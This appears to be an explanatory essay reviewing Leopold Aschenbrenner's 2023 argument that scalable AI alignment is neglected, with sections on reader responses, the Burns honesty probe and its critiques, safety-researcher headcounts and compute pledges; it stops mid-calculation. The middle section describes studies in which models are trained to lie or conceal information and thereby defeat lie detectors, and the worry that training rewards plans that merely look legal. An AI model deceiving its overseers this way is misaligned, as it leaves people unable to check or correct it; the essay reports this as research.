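# "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment": Leopold Aschenbrenner's case that alignment research gets too little effort

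## What did Aschenbrenner argue in 2023, and how did readers respond?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its operators intend. When a chatbot drafts an email, a person can read the draft and see whether it is any good. Scalable alignment is the harder version of the problem: it concerns systems more capable than the people supervising them, whose work those people can no longer check by reading it. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that hardly anyone was making a serious attempt on the harder version, and that a serious attempt could succeed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work.)

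Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he published the essay on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. He had graduated from Columbia University in 2021 as valedictorian, with a degree in economics and mathematics-statistics. He spent most of 2022 at the Future Fund, a grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and resigned with his colleagues on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He joined OpenAI later in 2023. Readers discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, an older site with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

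### Why human supervision should fail

In 2023, AI labs aligned their chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the lab trains a second model to predict those ratings, then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method depends on the raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Aschenbrenner asked his readers to imagine "GPT-7", a future model with access to software tools and the internet, which proposes a long series of actions and a large amount of code for running a business. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. If the plan is too complicated for anyone to follow, raters can't mark down an illegal version, so training can't discourage it and may even reward plans that merely look legal. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*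 (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already raised the general worry that a model that learns to produce highly rated text may learn errors that the raters cannot detect. A mild form of this problem has since appeared in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

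In a second example, which mattered more to Aschenbrenner, GPT-7 designs a more advanced AI system, hundreds of thousands of lines of code long, and a method for keeping it safe. Someone has to decide whether the method works, and asking GPT-7 helps only if they can tell that its answer is honest. Aschenbrenner expected most of the serious danger to come from these successor systems.

Aschenbrenner wanted alignment to make AI systems obedient. In an older example of AI risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a company tells an AI to make paperclips and the AI turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Aschenbrenner thought this example misplaced the difficulty. In his view, an aligned system makes paperclips if its user wants paperclips, and the unsolved problem is getting a very capable system to reliably do what its operator asks.

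### The argument in five steps

1. Few people work on the problem: by his rough count, one for every 300 or so researchers in the rest of machine learning.
2. Little of their work aims at its core, which is how to supervise systems that people cannot supervise.
3. The problem is real, for the reasons just given.
4. It is solvable.
5. So it deserves an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that hurried covid vaccines into production, with billion-dollar budgets and the best machine-learning researchers in the world.

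The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or something about as bad, at roughly 5% over 20 years. He was also unsure that AI would ever automate all intellectual work, and thought something like 90% more likely. But 5% is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake. If a large programme removed just a tenth of that risk, or half a percentage point, the expected benefit would be equivalent to saving about 40 million of the eight billion people now alive. So step 5 can hold even if step 4 is quite doubtful, provided that extra effort improves the odds at all.

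The 5% estimate seems to assume much of the effort Aschenbrenner was calling for, though. Part of his optimism came from expecting a strong public reaction to AI, like the one in March 2020, when Americans went from ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. The risk would be higher without that effort, but he gave no number for it.

### What he made of the existing research

Step 2 relies on a brief survey of the field, which Aschenbrenner himself called stylized and incomplete. He was most sceptical of theoretical work. Paul Christiano, who had led language-model alignment at OpenAI and was one of the main architects of RLHF, now ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he was looking for mathematical arguments about why neural networks behave as they do. Aschenbrenner respected Christiano but doubted the programme. Deep learning, he said, had advanced through experiment and "dumb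 hacks", small changes in network design that made training easier, and he expected alignment to advance the same way. He was blunter about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for abstract work on topics such as decision theory, saying that nobody would solve a machine-learning problem without working with machine-learning systems.

Some readers defended the theorists. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Jonas Hallgren answered that Christiano does get feedback from the real world, by writing out stories of how AI might go wrong and looking for the point where a proposal fails. A commenter in LessWrong's thread on the same post pointed out that MIRI's earlier work was aimed at new kinds of AI that would be easier to align, and was never meant to fix deep learning. That correction is fair, but it doesn't help much with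 the criticism, because the laboratories went on using deep learning.

Aschenbrenner was kinder about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts that people can understand. His complaint was about time, and he compared the work to securing a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics two hours before switching the reactor on. He was glad people were doing it in case AGI arrived late, but doubted that anyone would understand a GPT-7 well enough if AGI arrived early. He thought RLHF worked pretty well on the models of the day, and he would have stopped worrying if he believed it would work as well on superhuman ones.

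That left the laboratories' own plan. They would push RLHF as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone (scalable oversight), and finally hand much of the alignment research to AI systems that were aligned just well enough to be useful. Aschenbrenner called this the closest thing to a plausible plan anyone had, and he also found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one. He approved of the method, since trying things and correcting them is how science usually works. He objected to relying on it alone. Once AI could automate AI research, he thought, the step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year, and people who had to check each round of alignment work would hold it up. He also worried about how the plan would end. A laboratory fixes every failure it finds, the next model fails in some stranger way,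 and the fixes for that seem to work too. Is the superhuman model then safe to release? The laboratory would have to gamble, or else hold back a system that might have been fine. (By 2024 he thought better of this plan.)

Aschenbrenner's survey of alignment research had gaps. Jack Malde, on the Effective Altruism Forum, was surprised that it didn't cover inverse reinforcement learning, Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI should infer what people want from their behaviour and stay uncertain about it. Evan Gaensbauer made a more damaging point in the same thread, which was that "it might not work", "it depends on how fast things go" and "we may end up unsure" are true of every approach on the list. These are good reasons to want more than one plan, but they don't show that the laboratories' plan is especially bad.

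### Does slow progress show that the problem is intractable?

Aschenbrenner argued that the lack of progress on alignment was "~zero evidence" that the problem was intractable. He reasoned that all the effort put into alignment would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so it was unsurprising that it had not been enough to align AGI.

A small calculation bears him out. Let the prior probability that alignment is solvable be one half. Suppose that a small effort has only a 5% chance of finding a solution if one exists, so that it comes back empty-handed 95% of the time, and that it comes back empty-handed 100% of the time if none exists. After the effort fails, Bayes' rule gives

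P(solvable | no solution yet) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.487

The estimated chance that the problem is solvable falls from 50% to just under 49%. The failure of a large effort with a 70% chance of success on a solvable problem would have been much stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 23%.

But by the same calculation, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 9.5%. A weak test leaves everyone roughly where they began, so it gives a sceptic no reason to become an optimist, and the essay's heading "Alignment is a solvable problem" needs other support. One LessWrong reader downvoted the essay for putting an unsupported claim in a headline, and another, Stephen Fowler, remarked that there was no evidence of solvability at all.

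The calculation also records only whether the problem was "solved" or "not solved", but researchers learn more than that from a failure. If one method after another fails for the same underlying reason, that is evidence against tractability even when the total effort was small. "Solvable" also needs a deadline. Aschenbrenner was looking for plans that could work in under five years, and claiming that the problem can be solved that quickly is much stronger than claiming that it can be solved at all.

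### Alignment as an experimental science

In support, Aschenbrenner said that researchers could now run experiments on real models, whereas five years earlier they had mostly relied on thought experiments. He proposed thinking hard about which methods might still work on superhuman systems, then testing them on current ones. He was excited by one example, the paper by Burns and colleagues, which he described as a prototype for detecting whether a model is being honest. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, had helped him write the essay.

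Burns and colleagues started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They ran both versions through a language model and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Then they trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn the activations into a probability that each version is true, choosing the probe that made this quantity as small as possible:

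[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities towards adding up to one. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Training the probe doesn't require labels for which answers are correct. This made the method attractive, because nobody would know the correct answers to questions about a superhuman model's plans.

The probe answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the team put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model held up. Burns and colleagues presented these results as an initial step.

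A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula has no special connection with truth. A probe can get the best possible score by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether they contain the letter q. If it sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when the feature is present, and swaps them when it is absent, both terms of the formula are zero. The formula therefore doesn't determine which feature the probe finds, and in practice the probe tends to find whichever is most prominent in the activations. When the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones dropped to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes had learned to distinguish the two added words. When a prompt mentioned what someone called Alice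 thought of the film, the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion.

Later methods have the same weakness. Canavan and colleagues tried a range of them in 2026 under conditions closer to real use, and none was reliable. In one test, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data would be. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only one method scored above 0.75. That method, which had learned from the easy task of comparing numbers, where the answers are known, reached 0.87 on the larger of two models. The study used Llama 3.1 models, which were old by 2026, and left out methods that retrain the whole model, so its results aren't conclusive. They still apply closely to the GPT-7 example, because people who rely on such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways they can't notice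 won't notice when the method stops working.

Detectors that do learn from labelled lies have a mixed record. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie. All four did better on more capable models, which is encouraging for anyone worried about superhuman systems. The team then trained models to hide something, for example to treat the user as a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. Three of the detectors use a model's internal activations or the probabilities of its answers, and their median accuracy fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is guessing. The fourth, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, scored 82%, but this overstates its ability because the team had kept only training examples in which the reasoning gave the secret away. Cooney and colleagues conclude that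 current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Aschenbrenner was right that the field could do experiments, and they were good enough to show that his favourite example, the Burns method, didn't work. That is progress over thought experiments, but it isn't evidence that the problem can be solved, and there is still no good answer to "how do you know GPT-7 is answering honestly?" Theoretical work was also more useful here than his survey would suggest, because the case against the Burns method begins with a three-line proof.

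Some readers had deeper doubts about the essay's approach. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained on both sites that the essay wavered over how much current systems resemble the dangerous ones. People can study superhuman deception now only if it is continuous with the lies of today's models. Kulveit thought the problem was somewhat continuous, but that many solutions with a human in the loop would break down at some point. Another LessWrong commenter contrasted alignment research with capabilities research, which tries to make AI more able. Capabilities researchers need to find only one thing that works and can try again when something breaks, while alignment researchers have to find every way a system might fail, with no measurement that certifies success and perhaps no second try. This also somewhat weakens the comparison with Operation Warp Speed, whose scientists could run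 a trial to find out whether a vaccine worked.

The other half of Aschenbrenner's positive case was that machine learning is a huge field, and some of its best people could switch to alignment. He believed that OpenAI would gladly hire more alignment researchers if enough great ones existed. However, one reader had applied to DeepMind's scalable alignment team and found a small, fixed number of posts. The same reader added that people outside the laboratories can't easily work on the problem without access to models near the cutting edge. Another had left a technology job a year and a half earlier to look for alignment funding or a post, and reported that it was "not easy". These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that in 2023 the shortage was partly one of jobs and computing power, which an appeal to researchers would not fix.

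### The reception

Few reactions are on record, and they come from two communities that already took AI risk seriously. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum responded warmly, and those on LessWrong less so. A commenter on the Forum, Sanjay, called the essay some of the best writing on alignment for non-specialists. Lizka, who selected posts for the Forum to feature, chose it and mentioned that she knew Aschenbrenner. Kulveit thought featuring it was a bad decision because the essay caricatured other researchers and relied on phrases like "real science" and on Aschenbrenner's claim to have seen things up close. He also doubted that a newcomer with the same ideas would have been treated the same way.

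The highest-voted comment on the forum came from Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, who agreed with about 80% of the essay but rejected its central premise. He argued that people's values conflict, as do the interests of companies and nations, and that other animals have interests too. Because these parties aren't aligned with each other, he said, no AI system could be aligned with all of them, and the burden of proof was on anyone who disagreed.

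A user called yefreitor replied that alignment with everybody at once is probably impossible and also unnecessary, because a superintelligence that followed the wishes of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. This is close to Aschenbrenner's own position, since he had defined the task as obedience to an operator. Miller's objection does not apply to that task, but it does apply to what obedience would achieve, because obedient AI systems will pursue conflicting aims if their operators' aims conflict. Aschenbrenner's reply, in a footnote, was that societies already deal with people whose goals clash and could go on doing so, with AI police keeping other AI systems within the law.

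Others doubted that even the narrow target could be met. Greg Colbourn thought it might be impossible to align a superintelligence with a single person, because any gap in a powerful enough system's alignment would eventually be fatal. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on AGI development within the year. Brian Tomasik granted that each generation of AI might be kept aligned with the one before, but he still expected the eventual result to be strange. He wrote that our fish ancestors could have said much the same about their offspring, yet we do not care about what fish cared about. His argument applies directly to the successor systems that worried Aschenbrenner most.

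Miller also argued that believing alignment is solvable adds to the danger, because it gives AI companies a reason to press on and reassures the public that clever people have the matter in hand. He wanted the movement to focus on slowing or stopping AI. Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson in a companion post, *Want to win the AGI race?*, where he argued that society would not let a company release a system with a serious chance of destroying humanity. Neither had much evidence about how companies would behave. Gaensbauer added that the essay's advice had a drawback, because alignment work on cutting-edge models often makes them more capable too. Many alignment researchers had avoided such work partly for this reason.

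The essay left some sympathetic readers with nothing specific to do. Denise Melchin asked what should happen if it convinced her, most of the forum and half the graduates in her city. She wrote that its call for a very large effort was not an action plan.

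## How many people work on technical AI safety, and how are they counted?

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the claim that few people work on alignment. On For Our Posterity, he compared about 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers, which is 333 to 1, and rounded the ratio to 300 to 1. He took the 300 from someone else's count and thought it plausible "if we're counting generously". The 100,000 was a guess, and the only support he gave for it was that 30,000 people had attended ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. If he had counted only those attendees as machine-learning researchers, the ratio would have been 100 to 1.

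The two numbers in the ratio also have different criteria. The 300 are people trying to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, while the 100,000 are everyone in machine learning, so a researcher who improves software for spotting crop disease counts on the capabilities side. The 300 comes from Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). McAleese would have compared it with a narrower group, the researchers who push the state of the art forward. He thought this group was much smaller than the whole field, though almost certainly still larger than the number of safety researchers, but he gave no number. If 10,000 people met his test, the ratio would be about 33 to 1.

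The essay's own figures for the leading laboratories are similar. Aschenbrenner counted about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. He guessed 10 to 20 at DeepMind, out of more than 1,000, and 20 to 30 at Anthropic, out of just over 100, including people working on interpretability. The total is 37 to 57 people out of roughly 1,500, or 25 to 40 other employees for each person working on alignment. Many of those other employees were not researchers. The imbalance was still large, but at the companies closest to building AGI it was about a tenth of the headline figure.

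The denominator of 100,000 is a reasonable estimate of the pool from which Aschenbrenner hoped to recruit, but using it to judge whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research makes the gap look wider than it was.

### How McAleese reached 300

McAleese defined AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Technical safety research included machine-learning experiments and conceptual work. He counted governance, policy and studies of the field itself separately. His unit was the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people working half-time counted as one.

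He then listed 21 organisations and estimated how many technical safety researchers each had. The best source was a web page naming an organisation's researchers. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted the different names on its safety publications, or looked at LinkedIn. He estimated 25 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, 20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 15 at Anthropic. To find people outside these organisations, he looked through everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and added 80 independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. He did this by hand because a reader had noticed that an earlier version counted some people twice, once as forum authors and once as an organisation's staff.

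The total was 277, which he rounded to 300. He gave a range of 99 to 558, found by adding up the lower bounds for all the organisations and, separately, the upper bounds. This range is too wide if he overestimated some organisations and underestimated others, but about right if one mistake, such as a loose definition, affected every estimate. If there are 100,000 machine-learning researchers, the range implies between about 180 and about 1,000 of them for each technical safety researcher.

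McAleese's estimate was higher than most others from 2022, which put the number of technical researchers between 100 and 200. A few months later, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical work, which gives about 300 people, in line with McAleese's figure.

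Finally, McAleese estimated the field's growth. He had figures only for 2022, so he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero in the year it began to its 2022 size. He added up these estimated sizes for each past year and fitted an exponential curve, which rose by 28% a year and reached 1,000 researchers in 2028.

### The 2025 update

McAleese repeated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He found 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His new fitted curve for technical FTEs rises by 21% a year.

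That growth rate doesn't match his own totals. Going from 300 to 604 in three years takes

(604 / 300)^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

or 26% a year, and starting from the unrounded 277 it takes 30%. The fitted rate is lower because McAleese had changed how he filled in the past. He now assumed that every organisation had had its 2025 staff ever since it began. Anthropic, with 40 FTEs in 2025, therefore counts as 40 in 2021, although his earlier survey had found 15 there in 2022. Google DeepMind counts as 30 in 2010. Under this assumption the curve can rise only when someone starts a new organisation, and the early years come out too high, which makes the climb to 2025 look gentler than it was. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, where the model had about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

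The 26% figure partly reflects the second survey's wider coverage. The 21 organisations on the 2022 list had 197 FTEs then and 223 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a rise of only 13% in three years, during which several of them closed. Another 143 of the 604 FTEs were at groups that existed by 2022 but were missing from the first list, including 20 at a Stanford centre. The remaining 238 were at newer organisations, the largest being the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

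So part of the apparent growth came from McAleese finding people who were already in the field. If we assume the overlooked groups were as large in 2022 as in 2025, and count them in place of the 80 independents and students, some of whom probably belonged to them, the 2022 total becomes 340 and annual growth falls to 21%. The match with the fitted curve is a coincidence. This correction may go too far, because the overlooked groups had surely grown a little and the 2025 list has no row for independents. The field clearly grew, and 20% to 30% a year is a fair guess.

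### Is 604 too low?

Several readers thought the count was too low. In the LessWrong thread on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one pointed out that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. The reader argued that if each survey includes people the last one missed, the latest must be missing some too, and suggested an undercount of 50–100%, which would put the real total at 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed in part, since he had included more organisations. But he had also switched to assuming constant staff, which raises the figures for earlier years even if nobody was overlooked, so the size of the revisions is a poor guide to the undercount.

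Other complaints concerned particular entries. One reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30. Another was surprised at how few people McAleese had found there and at Anthropic. He replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that many more staff might do such work some of the time. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The corrected list has it once, with 30. McAleese also used a looser method than before, making what he called "an intuitive guess" after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

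80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* objects more broadly that McAleese's combined total of 1,100 includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses people elsewhere who do the same work under another name. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people now work on major risks from AI. That figure can't replace the 604, because it includes policy work and risks other than AI systems seeking power, but it suggests that counting by organisation leaves out many people.

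The figure of 604 is too high by Aschenbrenner's standards, however, because his concern was scalable alignment. McAleese's 2025 list includes security companies, forecasters, training programmes, and researchers who study how users trick today's chatbots into breaking their rules. Much of this work has other aims, and nobody has published a separate count of the people who work on scalable alignment.

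### Who counts as a safety researcher at a laboratory?

Estimates differ most for the AI companies. McAleese's 2025 list counts 85 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson described a "rough estimate" of the AI companies' staffing and called the imbalance disturbing. The numbers are available only second-hand. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news site, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3.4%.

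| | McAleese's 2022 count | Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay | McAleese's 2025 count | Olson's 2026 count, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | about 7 of 400 | 15 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 10–20 of over 1,000 | 30 | not given separately |
| Anthropic | 15 | 20–30 of just over 100 | 40 | not given separately |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 55 | 37–57 of about 1,500 | 85 | about 373 of over 11,000 |

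xAI adds almost nothing to Olson's total, so the extra company doesn't explain why it is more than four times McAleese's. Most of the difference comes from OpenAI, where one count has 15 people and the other about 200. Hiring between the two counts might account for some of that, but hardly for a thirteenfold gap. The likelier explanation is the definition. Mentat notes that Olson's column leaves "safety" undefined and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs. Someone who bans the accounts of fraudsters works on safety in the ordinary sense of the word, and so does someone who stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. McAleese would leave out the first, and might leave out the second as well.

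Both definitions are valid for different purposes. The wide count suits Olson's column, which was about how much effort goes into making AI products safe, including their effects on mental health. The narrow count is closer to what Aschenbrenner's argument needs, though it still includes people he would not have counted. He found 7 people at OpenAI a few months after McAleese found 20, because he counted only the team working on scalable alignment.

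### Counting publications

Another approach is to count what the labs publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. A Google Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke used these estimates to label each publication as safety or not, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

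The share had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. He acknowledged that his method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and that the three companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do.

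Readers of the LessWrong copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found worse problems. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site that Finke's program never visited. If Anthropic put more of its posts there over the years, that alone would make its curve fall. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Companies also rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could use it, but they publish safety research more freely. A company could move half its safety team to capabilities work, publish nothing about that work, and hardly change its score. Finke's curves are therefore better evidence of what companies choose to publicise than of what their researchers work on.

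### Has the ratio narrowed or widened?

Nobody has counted capabilities researchers across the whole field, so it is uncertain whether their ratio to safety researchers has widened. Technical safety research grew by about 26% a year from 2022 to 2025 on McAleese's totals, so the ratio widened only if capabilities research grew faster than that. In the LessWrong thread on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader guessed that capabilities research grew 30–40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, a more than threefold increase at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. If Aschenbrenner's 100,000 capabilities researchers had increased at that rate, the ratio would have risen from 333 to 1 in 2022 to between 360 and 450 to 1 in 2025. If their number had stayed at 100,000, the ratio would have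 halved to 166 to 1. The first case is more likely, but papers and total employees are both rough proxies for the number of capabilities researchers.

The number of employees is an especially loose measure, because AI companies now hire large sales teams. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in one year sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

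The evidence about the laboratories is a little better, and it suggests that safety's share of staff has fallen. Olson's 3.4% for 2026 probably isn't comparable with the 2.5–3.8% implied by Aschenbrenner's figures for 2023, because Olson seems to have used a much wider definition. McAleese's two counts are closer to like for like. They rose from 55 to 85 while the companies' combined staff grew from about 1,500 to about 11,000, so safety's share dropped from 3.7% to 0.8%. Some of that drop isn't real, since the later staff total includes xAI, more salespeople, and the Google Brain researchers who joined DeepMind in 2023. His figures for the companies are also probably too low. Still, for the share to have held steady, the three companies would have needed about 400 technical safety researchers by his definition, nearly five times as many as he found.

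### How many would be enough?

A ratio may not be the best measure of neglect. When a reader called 1,100 people "puny" beside the millions who work in renewable energy, McAleese compared safety research with other large technical projects instead. He estimated that the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 people and the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine about 2,000 researchers, and argued that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. His figures came from ChatGPT, so they are rough. Both projects also had a single goal and central direction, whereas the 604 worked at 67 organisations on everything from mathematical theory to software security. The reader replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many.

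More people don't necessarily mean more progress, either. In a 2022 post, McAleese estimated what a larger field would produce using Lotka's law, a rule of thumb for how unevenly researchers publish. The number of people who write X papers is C / X^n, where C is the number who write just one. With n = 2.3, which fitted posts on the Alignment Forum, 80 people post once in six months, about 16 twice and about 6 three times. Doubling C doubles the total number of posts, so McAleese concluded that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But that result follows from the formula's assumption that newcomers will be as productive as the people already there, and they may not be if the field is short of senior researchers to train them. Headcounts also become less informative as AI systems take over more of the research.

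## Should a fixed share of AI budgets go to safety?

Aschenbrenner wanted a much larger effort on alignment but never said what share of the field's resources it should take. The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They released the paper in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published it the following May.

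One third is about ten times the 3.4% of staff in Olson's count. But Bengio and colleagues meant it to cover much more than alignment. It includes reducing bias, testing models for dangerous capabilities and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so a company could reach one third without adding anyone to scalable alignment. They also don't derive the figure. Much like Aschenbrenner, they argue that more work may help because these problems have had comparatively little, though nobody knows whether it can solve them in time.

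In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a stricter rule. The US government would require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The main purpose is to slow AI development, and the safety minimum would start at only 5% while regulators learned how to enforce it.

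Governments have so far asked for less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord committing them to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It dissolved the team less than a year later.

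For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and all of them said the team never got close to 20%. Its computing power came from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

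One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Even 20% every year was less than it sounded, because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute grows fourfold each year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute grew in the year to mid-2026, 20% of the original stock is 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

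The shortage seems to have limited the team's research. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence after Altman returned, though one said the team had lacked compute from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Without a definition or any public accounts, the team's compute depended on whether someone senior would fight for it.

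### A share of what?

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Reaching one third would take between five and six times as much. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants to give the public and governments a better view of AI development, and promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. For now, as Gan notes, the 6% is based on the company's best-effort labelling of its own work.

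It also doesn't measure Anthropic's total effort on safety. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a cutting-edge model. Safety's shares of staff, money and compute can therefore differ widely. If a company spends $500 million on researchers and $2 billion on compute, and a tenth of its researchers work on safety using 2% of the compute, safety costs $50 million in pay and $40 million in compute. Safety then gets 10% of research staff, 2% of compute and 3.6% of the budget. A law that said only "one third" would let the company choose which share to count.

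A harder problem is deciding which work counts as safety. Alignment researchers had good reason to regard RLHF as safety work, but it also turned systems that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for. A company that counted all its RLHF as safety could report spending a large share of its budget on safety while doing only what it would have done for profit.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That would include most RLHF. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the category will also cover some harmless work, because the boundary can't be drawn exactly and companies will try to exploit it. A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it would also give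 companies a reason to avoid research that improves both safety and capabilities, as much alignment work on cutting-edge models does.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the classification problem by proposing that companies be required to publish the code and results of whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might make their experiments less relevant by leaving out the company's real models and code to avoid leaking them. The project would therefore allow some exceptions, and auditors would have to decide on them.

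### What the economics supports

The economic case for spending much more is strong, and it doesn't require any exotic assumptions about the value of future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

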